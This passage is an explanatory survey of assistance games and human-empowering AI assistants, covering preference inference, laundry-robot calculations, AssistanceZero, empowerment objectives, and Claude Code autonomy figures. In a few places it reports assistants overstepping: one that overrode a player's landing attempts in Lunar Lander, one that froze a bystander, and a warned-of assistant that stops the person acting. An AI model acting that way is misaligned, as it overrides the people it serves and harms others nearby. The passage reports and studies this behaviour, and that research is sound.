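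A preference for simpler explanations does not rule out the perverse one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both takes only a short extra instruction, so "wants folding, picks the worst" is about as simple as "wants hanging, picks the best". The habit explanation is also among the simplest, because it needs little more than a description of what she does.

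They argue that a realistic account of a person is longer than these crude explanations because it has to say how strong each of her biases is and when each applies. That it is longer is a conjecture, based on the evidence that people disagree about what counts as rational and that nobody has found a simple procedure for separating preferences from mistakes.

The robot needs a normative assumption, which is an assumption about what people want or how they choose that it can't derive from watching them. The noisily rational model already includes one. Because β is positive, better actions are always more likely than worse ones, which rules out the perverse explanation. The robots in the earlier examples could learn from a single load of laundry only because a designer had given them this assumption.

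The laundry example is easy to settle in practice, but systematic biases are harder. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A robot could measure this effect more precisely by watching more purchases, but the measurements wouldn't show whether it should respect the higher price or correct it. Asking the person has the same limit, because the answer is also behaviour, and the robot has to assume something about how that behaviour relates to the person's wishes.

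### Preferences that change

A robot may also learn the truth and then keep acting on it after it has stopped being true. Suppose that after each load there is a 2% chance that the person's preference switches between folding and hanging. As before, the robot earns 1 for a load done the right way and 0 otherwise, never sees the reward, and learns her current preference whenever she does a load herself. The probability that its information is still right n loads later is

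½ + ½ × 0.96ⁿ

The probability that the robot is still right about her preference is 0.83 after 10 loads and 0.72 after 20. If the robot never observes her again, it will eventually be right only half the time. If it still assumes that her preference is fixed, it will remain completely confident.

When she does a load herself, it earns 0.5. The table shows the average reward for different schedules.

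| She does | Average reward per load |
|---|---|
| Every load | 0.50 |
| Every 2nd load | 0.74 |
| Every 8th load | 0.87 |
| Every 20th load | 0.82 |
| Every 50th load | 0.71 |
| Only the first | 0.50 in the long run |

The robot does best by checking her preference every eighth load. If f is the probability of a switch and h is what she earns, the best interval is roughly √(2(1 − h)/f) when switches are rare. A preference that changes a tenth as often therefore needs checking about a third as often, in this case every 23rd load. The robot should check more often when each check reduces earnings by less. If it can ask a question that reduces earnings by 0.1 without giving up a load, it should ask before every third load, and it then earns 0.95.

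The robot needs only a rough estimate of the rate of change. It checks every 23rd load if its estimate is ten times too low and every third load if it is ten times too high, and it earns 0.81 in both cases. Either error lowers its reward by about 0.06 per load, whereas assuming no change eventually lowers it by 0.37. A designer who has no idea how often tastes change should still allow for some change.

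A changing preference, unlike a fixed one, gives the robot a lasting reason to keep observing the person, because its belief drifts back towards even odds whenever it isn't watching. But the robot without a feature for delicate fabric would gain nothing from checking regularly, because it would misread her every time.

### Learning what her actions mean

Preferences can change much faster in the repeated games of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, where the person may have a different preference in every round. In each round, the person sees her current preference and acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both see the reward. The assistant has to learn which response suits each of her actions, and she has to choose actions it can interpret. It doesn't have to remember what she wants, since she signals it again each round.

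They measure success by assistance regret. This compares what the two earned with the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight. One policy in the pair maps her preferences to her actions, and the other maps her actions to the assistant's responses. The version for which they prove their main results is

(1 − 1/e) × (total reward of the best fixed pair) − (total reward earned)

where 1 − 1/e is about 0.63. The factor arises because she may have fewer actions than preferences. Suppose she has two buttons and six equally common cravings, and the assistant can cook three dishes. Dish A satisfies cravings 1, 2 and 3, dish B satisfies 4, 5 and 6, and dish C satisfies 2, 3, 4 and 5. With two buttons, she can call for only two different dishes. The best choice is A and B, which satisfies every craving. A method that adds the most useful dish at each step would start with C, and the second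 dish would then add only one more craving, for a total of five out of six.

This simple method can never do much worse than that. With k buttons, each new dish closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best plan. After k dishes, the gap is at most a fraction (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the best plan's value, and that fraction is always below 1/e, or about 37%. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use a more elaborate algorithm that also handles games in which her actions do useful work, but it relies on the same diminishing returns.

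The hardness proof uses games like the one with the buttons. Choosing the best k dishes is the maximum coverage problem, and guaranteeing a solution better than 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best is NP-hard. An efficient learning algorithm that beat this factor would imply that RP = NP, so fast randomised algorithms would exist for a huge class of problems that most computer scientists consider intractable. The limit concerns the worst case, so a particular household might do much better than 63%.

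If the human and robot have not agreed on a code in advance, the bound on their total shortfall grows as the 3/4 power of the number of rounds, so halving the bound on the average shortfall per round takes about 16 times as many rounds. With an agreed code, the bound on the total grows as the square root, and halving the average bound takes only about four times as many rounds. No algorithm can improve on the square root by more than logarithmic factors.

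The assistant's part of the algorithm is fairly simple. It runs a separate learner for each of the person's actions, and each learner adapts quickly enough to keep up when the meaning of that action changes. The person's part is much less realistic, because she has to compute a plan for both herself and the assistant and follow it.

The guarantees do not cover preferences that change in response to play. Suppose an opponent could pick each new preference after studying how the human and assistant had played. With three preferences, two human actions and a reward of 1 for a correct response, the opponent could always find a preference that the assistant would identify at most half the time. The best fixed pair of strategies would have been right at least two thirds of the time, so the human and assistant would score at least a sixth of a point less per round than that pair, however long they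 practised. Real preferences don't change in order to defeat an assistant, so this result is more a limit on what one can prove than a prediction of what will happen in practice.

The assumption that matters most for taking over is that the human acts in every round. The assistant can handle constant changes in her preference because each response follows a new signal, and it never has to decide when to leave her a turn. The laundry robot has to decide this because it gets new evidence only from the loads it leaves to her. If the assistant in these games also took over her part of the round, it would have no evidence about the preference it was responding to, and the guarantees would no longer apply.

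## Trained assistants: inferring goals, preserving options and doing delegated work

The laundry example has two possible human preferences. In the Minecraft experiment of Laidlaw and colleagues, the person has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, one for each house they might want to build. Earlier experiments with assistance games had fewer than 20. Nobody can assign a probability to each of that many goals one by one, or plan by working backwards from the last step, so the researchers trained a neural network to approximate these calculations.

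### Planning without a list of goals

The game takes place on a grid of 1,100 positions, each holding one of ten block types, including air. The person sees a blueprint of the house, but the assistant doesn't. At each step, each can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. They share a reward, gaining one point for every correct change to the grid and losing one for every wrong change.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard algorithm that learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The assistant learned to do almost nothing, because most of its early blocks were wrong and the shared reward also depended on the person's actions, which hid the effect of its own. When the researchers rewarded it only for its own blocks and added a training signal for placing them correctly, it built 7% of the house. But they warn that such a reward could be dangerous, because the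 assistant may gain by stopping the person from acting so that it can do the work itself.

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. The network reads the history of both players' actions and estimates four things:

- which block type belongs at each position
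- what the person will do next
- which assistant actions look promising
- how much reward is still to come

The search picks a possible assistant action, draws a human action from the predictions, adds both to the history and runs the network on it again. It repeats this many times and favours the actions that lead to the most reward.

Predicting each position separately takes only 11,000 probabilities, but it omits how the blocks depend on one another. If the house is going to be either all oak or all stone, the network gives even odds at every position and doesn't record that the blocks will match. This omission is less serious because the network makes new predictions after each action, so they can change everywhere once the person places a single oak block. The search also makes new predictions after each imagined action, so it can account for what the assistant will learn later, which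 the QMDP shortcut can't do.

With a simulated person, this assistant built 27% of the house. A version with no memory of earlier actions built nothing, even though it could see the current house and who had last changed each position. Turning off the search after training made no difference. The computationally heavy planning can therefore happen in advance, which partly addresses the concern that planning over beliefs is too slow for a robot at work.

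### Choosing a simulated person

The assistant needs a simulated person to train with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions, half of them with a human helper, and compared eight models of a builder, four of which are in the table. Prediction error is each model's cross-entropy on the actions of people building alone, and lower is better.

| Model of the builder | Prediction error | House built after 10 minutes |
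|---|---|---|
| Approximately noisily rational | 12.23 | 99% |
| Plans with AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitates the recordings | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitates the recordings and plans | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The noisily rational model, which most of the theory relies on, predicted people worst. Assistants trained with it or with the AlphaZero model also did worst when paired with the other simulated builders. Those two models finish nearly the whole house within five minutes, which may leave an assistant little to learn. The best assistants were trained with models that combine imitation with planning, although pure imitation predicted people slightly better. This fits Milli and Dragan's result that a model can predict behaviour better but be worse for working out what people want.

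The researchers compared AssistanceZero with two methods that resemble how companies train language models. One assistant learned to predict the builder's next action without seeing the blueprint, and acted only when it was confident, much like autocomplete. The other started from the same network and learned to imitate an expert human helper. A simulated person needed 245 actions when working alone, 240 with the autocomplete assistant, 241 with the imitator and 179 with AssistanceZero.

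Sixteen people then each built a house five times. After a practice round, they built alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper, in varying order. They rated the imitator's helpfulness 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's 3.1 and the human's 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. This is good evidence that an assistance game can produce a useful assistant when there are an enormous number of possible goals, but it covers only people who had a blueprint and so knew exactly what they wanted.

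### Waiting and being corrected

The assistant decides when to wait by comparing expected rewards, with no separate rule for waiting. Suppose its network gives a position a 40% chance of being oak, 30% stone and 30% air. Placing oak there would have an expected reward of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so it is better to do something else for now. If the person places oak blocks next to that position and the probability of oak rises to 90%, the expected reward rises to 0.8.

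The trained assistant watched the person outline the foundation and then dug it out. Later it worked out the structure of the roof from her first blocks and completed it while she built another part of the house. The assistant loses less by waiting than the laundry robot does, because both players act at every step. It can watch her choose without giving up a turn, and work on one part of the house while she reveals her plans for another.

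Mistakes are also easy to correct. Suppose the assistant builds a wall one row too high, and the eight wrong blocks lose the pair eight points. The human breaks one block, the assistant infers the right height and breaks the other seven, and the pair get all eight points back. They have lost some time, but she has used one action on the correction instead of eight. Participants in the study were impressed when the assistant removed several wrong blocks after they had broken one or two.

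This behaviour comes from a goal predictor that treats the broken block as evidence about the rest of the wall, not from a rule that someone programmed. Guessing this freely works well only because people can see a wrong block and remove it. An assistant that learned to do so in Minecraft would be a poor choice for washing delicate jumpers, because a wrong guess could ruin them.

### Preserving choice instead of inferring goals

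Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, proposed an assistant that doesn't infer a goal at all. It tries to increase the person's empowerment, a measure of how much her actions can influence what happens next. Like the information in her actions, empowerment is a mutual information, but between different things:

information about her wishes: I(her actions; θ)

empowerment: I(her actions; future states)

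Suppose the laundry robot is certain that she wants folding. An assistance-game robot then loses nothing by folding every load regardless of her orders, because it values her freedom to choose only as a way to learn what she wants. An empowerment robot would lose by doing this, because its objective includes that freedom, which keeps its value even when the robot could predict her choice. She has 1 bit of influence if the robot follows her orders, since she can bring about either of two results, and none if it always folds.

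When outcomes are certain, Du and colleagues' measure is the logarithm of the number of different states the human can reach within a fixed number of steps. In their example, a robot controls four doors. Opening door A is useless because she can't fit through it, and door D leads to the same place as door C. The robot therefore opens B and C and lets her choose. A robot that infers goals might wrongly conclude that she wants B and leave C shut.

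They tested this on a grid where heavy blocks trap a simulated person. The assistant can move the blocks, but it can't see her goal. The table shows how often she reached the goal and, in brackets, her average number of steps when she succeeded.

| Assistant | She starts in a corner | She starts in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
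| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Infers the goal, with every square a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Increases her empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |

Goal inference failed when the assistant moved a block onto the human's goal. She then waited next to the block, the assistant learned nothing more from her, and neither made any progress. An empowerment assistant would have moved the block out of her way because the block limited where she could go. Better inference might also have solved part of the problem, since waiting beside a block suggests that the goal is underneath it. But that would not have helped an assistant whose list of goals left out the right one. She was slower with the empowerment assistant, however, taking nearly twice as many steps from the centre as with an assistant that had the right goal among two candidates.

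Du and colleagues also tested a rough version with 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player tries to land a spacecraft between two flags. An assistant could change the player's commands. Giving the assistant a bonus for states from which random commands led to widely different positions raised successful landings from 17% to 33%. The assistant kept the craft slow and stable, which made it easier to steer. When the bonus was too large, however, the assistant kept the craft hovering and overrode attempts to land. Landing ends the game and so removes all further choice, which means that too large a bonus for preserving choice can prevent the landing the player wants.

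### What she could do and what she does

Calculating everything a person could do soon becomes impractical. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, use effective empowerment, which depends on how she actually behaves:

E = Σ γᵗ × I(her action at time t; a later state | the current state)

To estimate it, they train two predictors of later states, one that takes her current action as input and one that doesn't. If the first gives a state a probability of 0.8 and the second gives it 0.4, her action accounts for log₂(0.8 / 0.4) = 1 bit. The assistant's reward is the average of these values.

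Calculating empowerment from her actual behaviour changes what the assistant protects. In the laundry example, where the robot carries out whatever she orders, her effective empowerment is 1 bit per load if she orders each method half the time, 0.29 bits if she orders folding 95% of the time, and zero if she always orders folding. A robot that maximises this measure therefore has no reason to preserve a choice she always makes the same way. Du and colleagues' version would still count the choice as 1 bit, because she could choose differently.

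Myers and colleagues tested their assistant in Overcooked, a cooking game, with a simulated partner that imitates human players. The table shows the average reward in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | AvE | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

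In one recorded game, the assistant waited until its partner had put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to the same pot, although a different pot was nearly full. It did this without a model of what she was cooking.

The results show that this way of estimating empowerment works in larger games than the earlier one did. They are weaker evidence on whether empowerment is better than goal inference, because the reward-inference assistant performed poorly. It did only slightly better than random actions in the first kitchen, about as well as them in the second and much worse in the third. The study had no human participants.

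### How influence relates to reward

Myers and colleagues also prove a bound that connects her influence to the reward she obtains:

√E ≤ (β / e) × J

J is her average reward over all the objectives she might have, on a scale from 0 to 1, and e is about 2.718. E is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. For example, if β = 2 and E = 0.04, J must be at least 0.27.

The proof goes through the information that human actions carry about the reward. Over a long enough period, the state of the world no longer depends directly on what she did at one moment. It still depends on her objective, because her objective shapes everything she does. Her action can therefore tell us about the distant future only through what it reveals about her objective, so

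I(her action; distant future) ≤ I(her action; her reward function)

A noisily rational person's actions can reveal her objective only if some actions are worth more to her than others. The proof uses this to show that the information they reveal is at most (βJ/e)², which gives the bound. If her actions have a lot of influence over the distant future, they must also reveal a lot about what she wants, and she must be getting some of what she wants.

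The proof needs four assumptions:

- She is noisily rational.
- Before she acts, she is equally likely to have any pattern of preferences over states.
- Every state stays reachable, so nothing she or the robot does is irreversible.
- The horizon is very long (γ is close to 1).

These assumptions limit what the bound guarantees. The second treats a person who wants her jumpers ruined as no less likely than one who wants them clean, and the result is an average over all such people. Under the third, a jumper can't be ruined for good, yet permanent damage is the sort of mistake a cautious assistant most needs to avoid. And if the immediate effect of each action fades over a long horizon, E may be small, and then the bound guarantees little reward. The theorem gives a reason to expect influence and reward to go together, but it doesn't show that an empowerment assistant is safe for any particular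 person.

The main risk, which Myers and colleagues acknowledge, is that an assistant that values choice for its own sake may get in the way of worthwhile goals, since many of them close off others. A family that has a child has fewer options for holidays, for example, but nobody would want an assistant to stop them from having one for that reason. Such an assistant needs some way to recognise when a person wants to commit. Goal inference handles this better, provided that the right goal is among the candidates. Where it may not be, preserving the person's options is a sensible fallback, and Du and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches.

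### Whose choices count

Helping one person keep her options open may reduce someone else's options. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put a user, an assistant and a bystander on small grids with movable boxes. The assistant worked only for the user, either by inferring her goal or by increasing her empowerment. The table shows the share of 100 random layouts in which the bystander's effective empowerment was lower than with an assistant that acted at random.

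| What the assistant can do | Empowers the user | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The large difference in the last row depends on how each assistant models the bystander. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as interference with the user's goal and freezes the bystander to prevent it. The empowerment assistant assumes random movement when it calculates the user's options, so it has less reason to freeze the bystander.

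In some layouts, the assistant harmed a bystander by doing nothing. The bystander started out trapped in a corner by a box, and the assistant didn't move the box because the user never needed to go to that corner.

Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of both people's empowerment. In the 106 layouts where an assistant serving only the user had reduced the bystander's empowerment, this one increased it in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user earned significantly less reward. The baseline is debatable because it is a random assistant, which sometimes clears a path by accident, and results from simulated people on a five-by-five grid are weak evidence of how often the problem arises elsewhere. Still, the experiment exposes a gap in the two-player model, which gives the robot no reason to care about anyone else's choices unless the user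 does.

### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies effective empowerment to a language model that suggests code. Programmers often accept a long suggestion and then have to repair the part that rests on a wrong assumption. The goal is an assistant that writes the obvious part and stops where the programmer has a real decision to make.

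The training method needs only existing programs. It cuts a program at a random point and uses a language model to estimate how likely the next tokens (words or parts of words) are. It trains the assistant to write the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold, then stop. If each token has a probability of 90%, a threshold of 80% allows two tokens, since 0.9³ is about 0.73, and a threshold of 6% allows 26.

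Predictable code carries little information, so a programmer has little influence over the program while she types it. Once the assistant has written that code, her next action has more influence. Like a count of bits, this measure of influence ignores the value of the information. A variable's name, for example, is hard to predict and appears throughout the rest of the program, but it usually makes little difference to the result.

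In simulations with 554 programming problems, a larger language model played the programmer. It solved 192% more problems on average with assistants trained this way than with assistants trained on a fixed length of code.

Eighteen people then used two assistants for 15 minutes each. One had the new training, with the threshold at about 6%, and the other was the untrained model, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

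| | Trained to stop at decisions | Untrained, 20-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Share accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

Most participants (78%) said they would rather use the trained assistant. They accepted about 17 of its suggestions each, compared with about 21 from the other assistant, so they probably liked it because it interrupted them less and left them less to repair, not because it produced more finished code. These figures measure preference and acceptance rather than the quality of the programs, and all the tasks were competition problems.

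Predicting the next step worked here, although the autocomplete assistant in Minecraft was nearly useless. One likely reason is that people mostly write text in order but can place the blocks of a wall in any order, so the next block may be hard to predict even when the finished wall is completely predictable.

This assistant decides only whether to continue or stop. Ellis and colleagues avoid clarifying questions because these interrupt the programmer. Laidlaw and colleagues propose, but have not tested, a way to train a language model that would also teach it when to ask. Another model would play a user with a hidden task, the two would exchange messages, and a judge with access to the task would score the final result. For code, θ could be a set of hidden tests. An assistant trained over whole conversations would then benefit from asking a question whenever the answer improved the final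 program enough.

Sometimes a person wants to do work herself even though an assistant could easily predict it. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) includes tests in which a student asks a language model for guidance without the answer. The model scores well if it helps her but leaves her to work out the answer.

### Agents that do the whole task

Many programmers now hand whole tasks to coding agents. An agent reads the files, edits them, runs the tests and returns a finished change, making choices that the programmer would once have made.

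To see how this affects the evidence, suppose a program needs 20 independent choices. For 15 of them, 95% of programmers would choose the same option, and for the other five, opinion is evenly split. The agent knows these percentages but nothing else about her.

| Who chooses | Choices she would have made differently | Information about her wishes |
|---|---|---|
| She makes all 20 | 0 | 9.3 bits |
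| The agent makes the 15 routine choices and she makes the other five | 0.75 | 5 bits |
| The agent makes all 20, after asking about the five open ones | 0.75 | 5 bits |
| The agent makes all 20, and she accepts the result only if every choice is right | 3.25 | 0.11 bits |

Leaving the programmer five of the 20 choices preserves more than half the information. Having her only accept or reject the finished program preserves almost none, because she will nearly always reject it and her rejection doesn't show which choice was wrong. If she explains what she would change, the agent learns much more, but only about the choices she notices.

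Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code. By default, Claude Code asked for permission before each action, but users could let it proceed automatically. The study reports that users who signed up after September 19, 2025 increasingly let it run without any manual approval as they gained experience. According to jc-aiwiki's notes on the study, full automatic approval rose from about 20% of sessions among people with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% among those with 750 or more, and the rate at which people interrupted the agent rose from 5% after about ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users.

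These two trends are compatible. A user who approves every action has little need to interrupt, but once she lets the agent run, she has to step in when she sees a problem. CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* describes the change as a move from reviewing each action to intervening only when needed.

The figures compare people with different amounts of experience, so they don't prove that experience caused the change. People who trust the agent may be more likely to keep using it. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reprints the caution that part of the change may come from users adjusting the default settings to suit a preference for independence. A higher interruption rate might mean that experienced users watch more closely, take on harder tasks or have learned to spot mistakes. The study also wasn't designed to test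 assistance games.

According to jc-aiwiki, a typical turn, the stretch of work between one human message and the agent's next stop, lasts about 45 seconds. The longest turns, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between autumn 2025 and January 2026. A person watching may see everything the agent does in 45 seconds, but she is likely to miss some of what it does in 45 minutes, so the agent can infer correspondingly little from her silence.

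Step-by-step approval doesn't necessarily provide much more evidence. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and suggests that reviewing them can become a habit. At that rate, each answer carries at most 0.19 bits of information on average, and less if people approve without reading. An agent that stops asking may therefore lose little information about what users want, though refusals of the other 3% may have prevented serious mistakes.

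The agent can also start the exchange by asking a question. AI Agent Economy's *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a blog post about the same research, reports that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification twice as often as people interrupted it. If that holds for a wide range of tasks, the agent's questions are now a major source of evidence about what a person wants, alongside her original request, her interruptions and her changes to the finished work. The agent then has to recognise which of its choices she would have wanted to make herself.
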